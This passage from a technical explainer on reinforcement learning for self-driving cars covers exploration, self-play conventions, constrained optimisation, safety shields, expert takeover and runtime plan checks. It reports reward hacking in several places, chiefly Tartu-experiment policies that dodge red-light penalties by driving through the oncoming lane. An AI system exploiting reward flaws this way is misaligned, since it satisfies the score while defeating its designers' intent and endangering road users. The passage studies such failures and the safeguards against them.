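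Sarsa uses the next action $a'$ that the agent actually takes, even when that action is random. Its values therefore include the risk of slipping, and it learns the 17-step path. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action next, so it learns the 13-step path, and the agent keeps falling off during training.

If the noise then stops, the Sarsa agent still takes the long way round, although the edge has become safe. PPO also learns from the actions its noisy policy takes, so it can make the same mistake. Suppose a car can pass a parked lorry with 40 centimetres to spare, but random steering sometimes made it scrape the lorry in training. The policy may learn to wait behind the lorry or to swing wide into the oncoming lane. The deployed car no longer steers at random, so waiting delays it needlessly and swinging wide creates a new and unnecessary danger.

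Gradually reducing the noise during training gives the values time to adjust, and in the cliff example both methods then settle on the short path. But that path is right only if nothing else disturbs the agent. Real roads are slippery and real steering is imprecise, so a driving policy needs some margin. Developers can teach the policy to leave one by putting the randomness in the simulated vehicle instead of in the policy's choices. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent without showing the policy the variation. Without this variation, the cars steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

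### When the other drivers are learning too

Unlike the cliff, which stays in the same place throughout training, traffic changes if developers use *self-play*, in which copies of the policy drive the other vehicles. Self-play is attractive because it supplies reactive traffic without scripts or recordings, and the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. But every driver is exploring, and every update changes all of them at once.

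In self-play, experience goes out of date because the other cars are learning too. Early in training, they may brake for anyone who pulls out, so pulling out earns a good score. Later they may learn to hold their speed, and the same action causes a crash. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a self-play system from the simulation company Applied Intuition, partly corrects for this. It weights each recorded action by how likely the current policy is to choose it compared with the policy that recorded it, with an upper limit on the weight. This corrects for changes in the learner's own choices, but only new rollouts can show how the other cars would respond now.

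Self-play creates a lasting problem when the copies of the policy agree on a convention that people do not share. Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked street. They pass safely if both move right or both move left, and collide otherwise. Both conventions earn the same reward, so self-play could settle on moving left and produce a perfect record. The same policy would then collide with every human driver who moves right. Lane markings and a penalty for driving the wrong way prevent this simple case, but they do not determine who goes first at a junction or how small a gap is acceptable.

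More varied traffic makes it harder for a policy to rely on one convention. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in varied traffic using *Gigaflow*, a simulator that runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 vehicles in each. Every vehicle has its own random reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives its own weights as input but not those of the other vehicles. Up to 5 per cent of the vehicles occasionally fail to register other cars, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The program excludes these vehicles' rollouts from the training data, so the policy learns to cope with them without imitating them.

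Varying the reward does not change how simulated road users can move. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow applies the same vehicle dynamics to cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A simulated pedestrian therefore cannot step sideways or turn on the spot as a real one can.

#### Adding a little human driving

Another approach is to keep self-play close to human behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small imitation policy on recorded driving. They then froze it and used it as an anchor during self-play, adding this penalty to the training loss:

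$$\lambda\sum_a h(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{h(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

Here $h$ is the imitation policy, $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $o$ is the observation. The penalty grows when $\pi$ gives little probability to an action that $h$ often takes. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

The trained policies were tested in 10,000 unseen scenes in which the other road users repeated recorded human behaviour. Each self-play policy had trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

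| Training | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Off-road with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with 3 hours of human data | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation with 52 days of human data, then closed-loop tuning | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchoring self-play to a policy trained on half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and serious ones by even more. About 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions under self-play alone involved a change of speed above 15 mph, compared with about one of the 62 under the anchored policy. The benefit came from combining human driving data with self-play. The policy trained only on human driving completed just 28 per cent of scenes without a collision or leaving the road when it controlled every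 vehicle.

However, the anchored policies left the road about twice as often. Human conventions also explain only part of the improvement, because the anchored policies drove more slowly, which would reduce collisions even if the original policy had shared every human convention. They took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, against 38 for policies trained by self-play alone. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the faster driving to discounting, which makes an early arrival worth more.

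Training in changing traffic also has advantages. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies only against replayed humans, the at-fault collision rate was 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in replay but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the policy drove together. This suggests that practising with reactive, changing partners made the self-play policies more robust. However, the replayed humans could not respond to the tested car, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about driving among people. In the 200 most difficult interactions, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

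### Flaws that a wide search uncovers

A reward is an imperfect description of good driving, and the policy learns whatever scores best under it. *Reward hacking* is scoring well through behaviour the designers did not want. Exploration makes this more likely because the policy tries more behaviours that might exploit a mistake in the reward.

A reward that seems sensible can still favor running a red light. Suppose a car earns 1 point for reaching a destination just beyond a light and loses 0.8 points for running the light. With ten decisions a second and $\gamma=0.99$, waiting ten seconds reduces the value of the destination from 1 to 0.37. That loss of 0.63 is smaller than the penalty, so the car does better to wait. But if the wait is a minute, the value falls to almost nothing, and running the light becomes the better choice.

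Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds. They report that the policy also waits at much longer lights in benchmarks. It has no memory of how long it has been waiting, which probably helps. But the limit only keeps the policy out of situations in which running the light would earn more reward than waiting. It does not change the reward in those situations.

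The simulator can have flaws too. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road, until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip. In Gigaflow, once the cars rarely crashed, programming errors caused most of the remaining incidents. Some errors were gaps of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes, and the simulator counted a car crossing one as having left the road. The team found such errors by repeatedly training policies and watching recordings of their failures. A learned world model can have a similar flaw if it predicts that a dangerous action will end safely.

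### The Tartu experiment

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues published an unusually detailed account of how a self-play policy fails. They followed Gigaflow's general approach and aimed to eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Their training map covers 436 kilometres of the city's lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles in an area 200 metres square, plus parked cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths. Traffic lights were off in half the episodes and changed at random times in the others.

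The researchers trained two networks with about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth of Gigaflow's size. One used Deep Sets, an architecture that summarises lists of objects, and accumulated 630 years of driving. The other was a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and accumulated 57 years in similar computing time. Both performed far worse than Gigaflow on three sets of CARLA routes. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

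| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The comparison favours Gigaflow because it trained on modified versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies had never encountered them. Collisions explain little of the difference. Across all three sets, the Transformer collided with 15 vehicles and one pedestrian, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. The policies lost most of their points by taking wrong turns, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules.

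The researchers then watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and 117 stop-sign violations. The last column below combines their explanations with inferences from the published reward.

| What happened | Share | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| The car had crossed the line before the light turned red | About 84% of red-light violations | Benchmark mismatch, since CARLA also penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction |
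| The car drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane | About 16% of red-light violations | A flaw in the reward, which exploration found |
| The car did not stop, but had no other vehicle to yield to | 62% of stop-sign violations | Missing reward and benchmark mismatch |
| The car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign | 24% of stop-sign violations | Missing reward and benchmark mismatch |
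| The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% of stop-sign violations | Missing reward, perhaps with too much reliance on others to give way |

The oncoming-lane manoeuvre is the clearest case of reward hacking. The stop line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so a car could avoid the penalty for crossing it on red by driving round it. Cars were also penalised for facing the wrong way, but the size of that penalty varied between cars. For half of the cars in training, the penalty for two seconds in the oncoming lane was at most 0.05 points, calculated from the published formula, while the penalty for crossing the stop line on red could be up to 1 point. Even at the highest setting, which the researchers used for testing, the penalty for those two seconds was only about 0.5 points.

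Exploration helped the policy find this route. Less exploration would have made the discovery less likely, but the route would still score well. Sisask and colleagues propose a better remedy, penalising any driving through the junction while the light is red. It remains unclear why Gigaflow had very few red-light violations with an apparently similar reward.

The stop-sign failures have a simpler cause, which is that the reward does not penalise cars for crossing stop lines. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are far more common there, so the researchers chose to omit the penalty for both. A policy cannot learn to stop at an empty junction from this reward, however well it explores.

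In another test, the policy followed a convention that human drivers do not share. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road approached the same junction or roundabout on course to collide. No scene ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them. A human driving that car would expect the other to wait. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority.

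The policy also relied on cooperation in CARLA. It sometimes pulled out to pass one vehicle while another was approaching, and then its car and the approaching one both braked and stayed stopped.

Sisask and colleagues did not vary the amount of exploration, so we cannot tell from their results whether less exploration would have prevented any of these failures. Most of the failures they classified came from the reward or from differences between training and the benchmark.

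### How well self-play can work

Gigaflow is strong evidence that exploring on a huge scale need not produce erratic driving. Its policy started without human examples and covered 1.6 billion kilometres in training. In a long simulated test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues recorded more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For comparison, they cite about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and 24,800 kilometres per crash in a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco that counted crashes more broadly.

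However, the test conditions were favourable. The researchers reduced the random disturbances, let the cars make decisions more often and set every vehicle to prioritise safety. The other drivers were also copies of the same policy, so the 3 million kilometres measure how well the policy drives with itself. The figure would not be lower if the policy relied on a driving convention that people do not share.

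Tests with other kinds of traffic provide more evidence about this weakness. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, the other vehicles followed recorded human paths while a simple program controlled their speed. Gigaflow's policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged that only five were both the policy's fault and avoidable.

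There were only five avoidable at-fault collisions, but each scene covered less than 100 metres, so the total distance was at most 4,400 kilometres. That is one such collision every 880 kilometres or less. This figure is not an estimate of the policy's crash rate on real roads, because the recordings contain more difficult interactions than ordinary driving, and faulty sensor data or aggressive simulated drivers contributed to some of the collisions. The distance between incidents therefore depends strongly on the test.

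TerraZero extended the approach to real street maps and more varied traffic. Wu and colleagues warn that a policy that trains only against copies of itself can settle into "degenerate, perfectly symmetric equilibria", so they added cars that follow fixed rules, crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. On val14, a standard set of scenes from the nuPlan driving benchmark, TerraZero scored 94.19 out of 100, against 93.8 for Gigaflow. On InterPlan, which modifies nuPlan scenes to include rare situations such as accident sites, it scored 70.87, against 63.66 for the best earlier planner.

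The InterPlan result shows that self-play can produce a policy that handles difficult traffic. It is weaker evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar situations, because the test scenes resemble those TerraZero was trained on, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the policy scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress.

TerraZero also comes close to methods that use human data. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model trained on human driving, because policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably among people. In a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, Wu and colleagues report vehicle scores of 0.740 for TerraZero and 0.741 for *SPACeR*. For pedestrians and cyclists, *SPACeR* scored 0.729 and TerraZero 0.688. Human data therefore seem to help most with road users whose movements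 are hardest to capture in a reward.

Small differences between such systems are hard to interpret unless each system is trained several times. Exploration is random, so two runs with identical settings but different random seeds can discover different behaviour early and collect different experience as a result. It is hard to tell from the published results how large this effect is. Sisask and colleagues base the margins for their CARLA scores on driving each route three times, not on training the policy again. Cornelisse and colleagues list a single training seed and report the results of their best trained policies. A company that retrains its policy for a new release could therefore get a noticeably different driver without changing any settings. To check for this, it would have to train several times and compare the policies' failures as well as their average scores.

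### Letting a cheaper policy explore

Wide exploration also takes a lot of computation, especially for a policy that drives from camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this computation by separating exploration from learning to use images. They first trained a small "teacher" by self-play for 25 billion steps. Each step took little computation because the teacher received lists of nearby objects instead of images. Then a "student" that received simplified images drove every vehicle in the simulator. In each situation the student reached, the program copied the scene, let the teacher drive on from there and trained the student to match the teacher's trajectory.

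In a comparison using a small image network, this method passed a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than self-play reinforcement learning directly from images. The score is the percentage of scenes completed minus the percentages with collisions or road departures. The factor of 3,000 overstates the saving because it leaves out the teacher's training and counts steps rather than computing time. For the larger networks in the main experiments, training the teacher took 24 hours on eight graphics processors, and training the student took 36 hours.

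The student learns from situations its own driving creates, but it does not have to discover good actions by trial and error. On HUGSIM, a test with reconstructed real scenes, the best student scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate people. It did worse in the scenes with the most aggressive traffic, 21.6 against 32.5, because it often yielded and got stuck. Across the whole test, however, its average collision speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation policy.

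A student that copies a teacher can also copy any reward hacking the teacher has learned. Rowe and colleagues also point out that the teacher can have information missing from the student's images. At the hidden crossing, a teacher that receives the position of a pedestrian behind the van can brake when someone is there and keep its speed when the pavement is empty. The student sees only the van in both cases. If the pavement is nearly always empty, most of the teacher's examples will train the student to keep its speed.

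## Restricting what the agent may try

A student that copies a trained teacher needs little exploration, but the teacher still has to explore. Developers can limit that exploration by capping the average harm it causes, blocking individual actions, letting an expert take over in danger, or checking the finished policy's plans in the car. Each limit also changes what the agent experiences and therefore what it can learn.

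### A limit on average cost

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers have to decide how many points of progress a crash is worth. A *constrained Markov decision process* avoids this by counting harm separately. At each step, the program records a cost $c_t$ as well as the reward, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

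$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

A common method subtracts the cost from the return at an exchange rate $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts that rate as training proceeds:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\qquad\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

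Here $J$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected cost, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. If the policy causes more harm than the limit allows, $\lambda$ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. If the policy stays below the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

At the hidden crossing, keeping speed earns 10 points and hits someone once in 100 passes, while slowing earns 8 and hits someone once in 2,000. Suppose the limit is one crash in 1,000 passes. Keeping speed causes ten times that many, so the penalty per crash, $\lambda$, rises until slowing becomes the better choice, at about 211. But slowing causes only half the permitted crashes, so $\lambda$ then falls until keeping speed is the better choice again. The policy that earns the most reward within the limit uses the whole allowance, keeping speed on about one pass in 19 and crashing exactly once in 1,000 passes on average.

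An average also doesn't show where the harm occurs. A policy that always crashes in one kind of scene and never crashes elsewhere meets the same limit if that scene makes up a thousandth of the runs. The estimate is noisy too. A batch of 100 slow passes contains no crash 95 per cent of the time, but a single crash puts the batch's crash rate at ten times the limit.

Early driving studies set loose limits. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained one policy to steer three cars through a junction. Each collision added a cost of 50, and the average cost per run was limited to 5, so a policy that crashed in roughly one run in ten would have met the limit. Discounting made the limit looser still. Their method kept the average cost near 5, while unconstrained PPO ended at about 30. The paper's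 claim to guarantee safety during learning holds only if an average cost of 5 counts as safe.

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) used a driving simulator that assigned a cost of 1 to every time step in collision, with a limit of 1 per run. A policy that hit something for a single step in every run would meet that limit, and the cost did not depend on the speed of impact. The experiments still showed why an adjustable $\lambda$ is useful. When the program subtracted the cost from the reward at a fixed rate, one algorithm drove well but caused many violations, and the adjustable version reduced them.

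### Shields and safe distances

A *shield* is a separate check that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. Unlike a limit on an average, it can stop a single dangerous action. The safety threshold on the novelty bonus in *ExploreVLA* is not a shield, because it only changes the reward and doesn't block actions. A shield needs a rule for what counts as unsafe. The best-known rule for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

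For two cars in the same lane, RSS asks how much room the rear car needs if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately:

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's acceleration during that time, and $b_r$ and $b_f$ are the two braking rates. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking at 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the distance is

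$$10+0.4+57.8-25.0\approx 43\text{ m}$$

Suppose a car at 20 m/s tries to merge between two cars travelling at the same speed, which would leave 25 metres in front of it and 25 metres behind. Gaps of this length, 1.25 seconds of driving, are common in dense traffic, but the rule requires 43 metres on each side, so the shield blocks the merge. The car would have to wait for a space of about 90 metres, including its own length, and on a short entry ramp it might have to stop first, which is itself dangerous.

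Much of the 43 metres comes from assuming that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front car. If both brake at 8 m/s², the required distance falls to 14 metres and the merge is allowed. The formula guarantees safety only under its assumptions, and choosing them means deciding how much risk to accept to make the car usable.

#### What a rescued agent fails to learn

A shield that always replaces the agent's dangerous actions also keeps the agent from learning what those actions would have caused. If the shield replaces the merge with staying in lane and the training program credits the result to the merge, the agent learns that dangerous merges end well. If the program records only the action the car carried out, the agent learns nothing about the merge.

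*Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019), a study from Ford, took a different approach by storing every blocked action as a collision without letting the agent try it. Its main rule required a gap larger than 15 metres plus the distance the cars would close in three seconds. At equal speeds, this allows the 25-metre merge that RSS forbids. But if the front car then braked as RSS assumes, it would stop after 25 metres while the merging car would need 68, and they would collide. With a stricter rule, the agent would instead store harmless merges as collisions.

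Without the shield, the agent in that study kept crashing and never learned a useful policy, while with it the policy converged after about 2,000 runs. But the trained policy still proposed actions that the shield had to block. Further training on the blocked actions reduced their number but did not eliminate them. Nageshrao and colleagues attribute the remaining ones to errors in the network or to rigid rules. Developers who train with a shield should therefore expect to need it on the road too.

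*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019), from Honda, describes a program that removes unsafe options before the agent chooses. The agent could wait at a junction or enter it at one of three accelerations. At each step, the program predicted where the other cars would be if they kept their speed, and it widened the margin around each car the further ahead it looked. It then removed any option whose predicted path overlapped another car's. The agent had no recorded collisions in training.

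The guarantee is much weaker than this result. In the paper's worked example, the probability that another car leaves its predicted margin is at most about 0.9 per cent, and that bound assumes its driver tries to avoid a crash. The margins also ruled out some actions that the researchers knew to be safe, so they call the final policies "possibly suboptimal". The agent could never enter a narrow gap, so it could not discover a better way through one.

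In simulation, developers could avoid this loss by copying the scene, letting the agent carry out the blocked action in the copy, and recording what happens, while the shield protects the main run. This takes extra computation, but the agent would learn from a simulated outcome instead of from the shield's decision to block the action. Developers could also measure how often the shield blocks harmless actions.

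### Letting an expert take over

A shield often has only a simple response, such as braking. An expert, which can be a person or another driving program, can carry out a complete manoeuvre and give the agent an example to learn from. The difficulty is deciding when the expert should drive.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, base this decision on a learned world model. Their system, SAGE-RL, predicts the probability $\hat c_t$ of a safety violation and its own uncertainty $\hat\sigma_t$, and combines the two into a number they call fear. The expert takes over if fear exceeds a threshold:

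$$F_t=\beta\hat c_t+(1-\beta)\hat\sigma_t>\tau_t\qquad\qquad \tau_t=\tau_{\max}-\rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

"Curiosity", $C_t$, is the error in the world model's last prediction, and $\rho$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so that fear is 0.4. If the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent keeps control in a familiar scene, where the threshold is near 0.7, but hands over to the expert in an unfamiliar one, where it is near 0.3. The expert then drives for several steps so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

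The agent later imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those its critic rates above the action the agent would have taken. An expert action rated 1 point better gets about 2.7 times the normal weight, and one rated 1 point worse gets about 0.4 times. This lets the agent improve on a mediocre expert if the critic's ratings are right.

Hu and colleagues tested the trained policies without the expert in 100 unseen scenes based on Waymo recordings, which they had altered to make other drivers more dangerous. SAGE-RL collided in 13.2 per cent of the scenes, compared with 43.8 per cent for soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm on which it builds, and 29.0 per cent for an earlier method with a predictive safety signal. On the unaltered scenes, SAGE-RL collided in 8.8 per cent and soft actor-critic in 21.2 per cent. Only SAGE-RL had an expert to learn from, so it is unclear from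 this comparison how much of these large gains came from well-timed takeovers and how much from extra demonstrations.

In another test, run in CARLA and similar to the hidden crossing, a pedestrian stepped out from in front of a parked truck. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was still colliding late in training. SAGE-RL, which could call on an expert trained on human driving and corrections, gradually developed a safer response. In the real-world tests, a small indoor robot moving at about 0.4 m/s reached its goal in all 80 runs, which is encouraging for the method but provides little evidence about cars in traffic.

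The fear signal may also be miscalibrated in highly unusual scenes, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and these are the scenes where the agent most needs it. One reason may be their formula for uncertainty, which averages the spread that each of several models predicts. If the models are all confident but disagree with one another, this average stays low, even though disagreement usually indicates a new situation. Curiosity does not fully solve this because the program can measure a prediction error only after the surprising event.

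SAGE-RL also uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit average fear, but a limit on the average permits exceptions, as it does for crashes. Hu and colleagues therefore add a penalty large enough that any trajectory ending in a violation is worth less than any safe one. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, $\gamma=0.99$ and a crash ten steps away, their formula gives a penalty of about 10.6, leaving out the fear term. This penalty deters a certain crash but not a small risk of one. A car that earns the full reward with a 1 per cent chance of such a crash has an expected return of about 99, while a perfectly safe car that earns 0.9 per step has a return of 90.

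#### Asking for advice when uncertain

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that too much expert advice can be harmful, based on experiments at junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The agent has several value networks, each trained on a different part of its experience. It asks for advice when these networks disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or when the worst predicted outcomes of its chosen action vary widely, which suggests a risky one. The expert is CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, and the agent cannot consult it in the final tests.

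The program requests expert advice when either measure is high compared with recent values. This avoids setting a threshold in advance, but it detects unusually uncertain moments, which are not always the dangerous ones. An agent that is badly wrong everywhere may never register an unusual moment. After a request, the expert drives for a set number of steps, and the agent must then drive alone for a while before it can request advice again.

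| Expert advice during training | Success at 75% traffic density | Success at full density |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| One step at a time, up to 50% of training | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Five steps at a time, up to 25% of training | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Five steps at a time, up to 50% of training | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Five steps at a time, up to 75% of training | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Single-step advice brought no benefit, probably because one corrected step does not show the agent a whole manoeuvre, just as random braking rarely becomes a slowdown. With a budget of 75 per cent, the agent did worse than with no expert. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to overreliance. Letting the agent end the advice early when it rated its own action higher raised success at the lower density from 0.64 to 0.72. The differences are modest compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation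 of about 0.05 in the best setting, and each setting used only three training seeds.

Expert takeover also restricts the choice of algorithm. PPO learns from actions sampled from its own policy, so an expert's actions would bias the update. Both systems instead use off-policy algorithms, which can also learn from actions the agent did not choose. Like the teachers in self-play, CARLA's controller has information that the agent's sensors may miss.

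### Repairing a policy after training

Changing a trained policy's whole network to fix some failures can cause others, so developers may prefer to change the policy only where it is about to fail. Guan and Li (2026) measured this side effect and proposed a narrower repair in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*.

Their method divides situations by what the original policy $\pi$ can still achieve. The *feasible set* contains every state from which $\pi$ would drive safely forever. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which $\pi$ would eventually crash but a different sequence of actions could bring the car back into the feasible set. To find the feasible set, the program starts with all states that are safe now and repeatedly removes those from which $\pi$ leads to a removed or unsafe state. It then trains a correction $\delta$ and applies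 it only in recoverable states:

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

The gate $g$ is 0 or 1. To train the correction, the program gives each state a recoverability score $G(s)$, which is 1 inside the feasible set, 0 in an unsafe state, and otherwise follows

$$G(s)=\beta\,\max_a G\big(f(s,a)\big)$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $\beta$ is a discount factor below 1. A state that can reach safety in five steps scores $\beta^5$, so faster recoveries score higher.

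In one recorded scene, the original policy slowed for a red light while a car from the side moved into its path, and they collided. The edited policy intervened three times, for about two seconds in total, and mostly sped up, passing the other car with 53 centimetres to spare. Removing either of the first two interventions brought back the collision. A shield that can only brake could not have produced this solution. However, the study counts a scenario as safe if the car avoids collisions and stays on the drivable area, so a repair that broke a traffic rule would still count as a success.

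Guan and Li then compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning of the whole network on the same training scenes. The last column of the table adds the scenarios each method failed to repair to those it made unsafe.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired, of 244 | Safe scenarios still safe, of 1,464 | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1,464 | 244 |
| Whole network retrained | 111 | 871 | 726 |
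| Edited policy | 117 | 1,451 | 140 |

Retraining the whole network on its failures tripled the number of unsafe scenarios. Editing reduced it by 43 per cent. The paper's summary gives 48 per cent because it doesn't count the 13 scenarios that became unsafe.

The paper's guarantee covers only "recoverable disturbances", defined as those that leave the car in a state from which it can still recover. The proof also assumes that both sets are known exactly and that each action has a single predictable result. In practice, neural networks estimate the sets, and the gate opens when the feasibility estimate falls below 0.3 and the recoverability estimate is at least 0.1. At the hidden crossing, the estimates would have to account for a pedestrian the car has not detected. Otherwise, the gate stays closed until the pedestrian appears, and by then the state may no longer be recoverable.

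### Checking plans in the car

*AutoAgent0* (2026) leaves the driving policy unchanged and checks its plans before the car follows them. A separate detection module describes the scene, and a rule-based verifier scores each plan with a version of PDMS and additional checks. If no plan passes, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, going around an obstacle or reversing. The verifier also checks this manoeuvre, and the model uses the feedback to revise it.

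On Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that includes unusual hazards, the system raised the success rate of the SparseDriveV2 planner from 63.4 to 83.4 per cent. The paper also reports results with the components added one at a time, which shows what each contributes.

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
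| With verifier and better scene description | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The verifier alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but it often left the car with no option but to brake. Adding recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again but nearly tripled the collisions. The version with the highest success rate therefore does not have the fewest crashes, and a developer has to decide whether success rate or crash avoidance matters more.

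A comparison on 160 routes showed the same conflict for RSS. Braking alone can prevent a crash without getting the car past the obstacle. Adding RSS braking to SparseDriveV2 raised its driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but reduced its success rate from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent. A monitor that slowed the car whenever the planner was uncertain reduced the success rate to 46.3 per cent.

The verifier relies on PDMS, so it may miss whatever that score misses. It also depends on the accuracy of its scene description. Success rose from 83.4 to 90.3 per cent when the simulator supplied the true positions of everything. Recovery decisions take on the order of seconds because of the vision-language model, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. These decisions can help a car that has stopped, but they are too slow when a pedestrian has just stepped out.

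#### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's driverless cars have a separate layer that checks every trajectory the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this design "non-negotiable". It argues that a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands is hard to trust because people cannot easily tell how it reaches its decisions.

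But the layer is also an AI system, which Waymo describes as using reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the Driver. Suppose the Driver produces a fatal plan once in a million miles and the layer misses one dangerous plan in 100. If the errors are independent, a fatal plan gets through once in 100 million miles. If the layer misses half of the Driver's fatal plans because both systems fail to detect the same objects, one gets through every 2 million miles.

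Waymo does not say how often the layer intervenes, how often it is wrong, or how much of its sensing and training it shares with the Driver. Those figures would matter for monitoring as part of a safety case. Waymo's driverless record is evidence about the complete system, so it does not show how safe the Driver would be without the layer.

#### The case against a separate layer

Developers who favour end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions, see a separate safety check as another source of error. The check usually works from a simplified description of the scene, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. The network uses the full sensor data and can detect details missing from the list, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road, so the check can overrule a decision based on more information. Fixed rules also fit unusual situations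 badly, and an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash. These developers argue that safe behaviour should be built into the network itself and improved with more data.

Waymo accepts part of this argument. It has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. *AutoAgent0* also supports the objection to crude checks, since RSS braking and the uncertainty monitor both made the planner complete fewer routes.

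The verifier sharply reduced collisions, and the full system improved every planner in the test, including the strongest, whose success rate rose from 85.0 to 90.3 per cent. These results do not support removing checks altogether. An end-to-end network also has no independent way to catch its own confident mistakes. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a check can be accurate enough that the crashes it prevents outweigh those its false alarms cause. Settling this requires road data on both kinds of crash.

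### Protection in training and on the road

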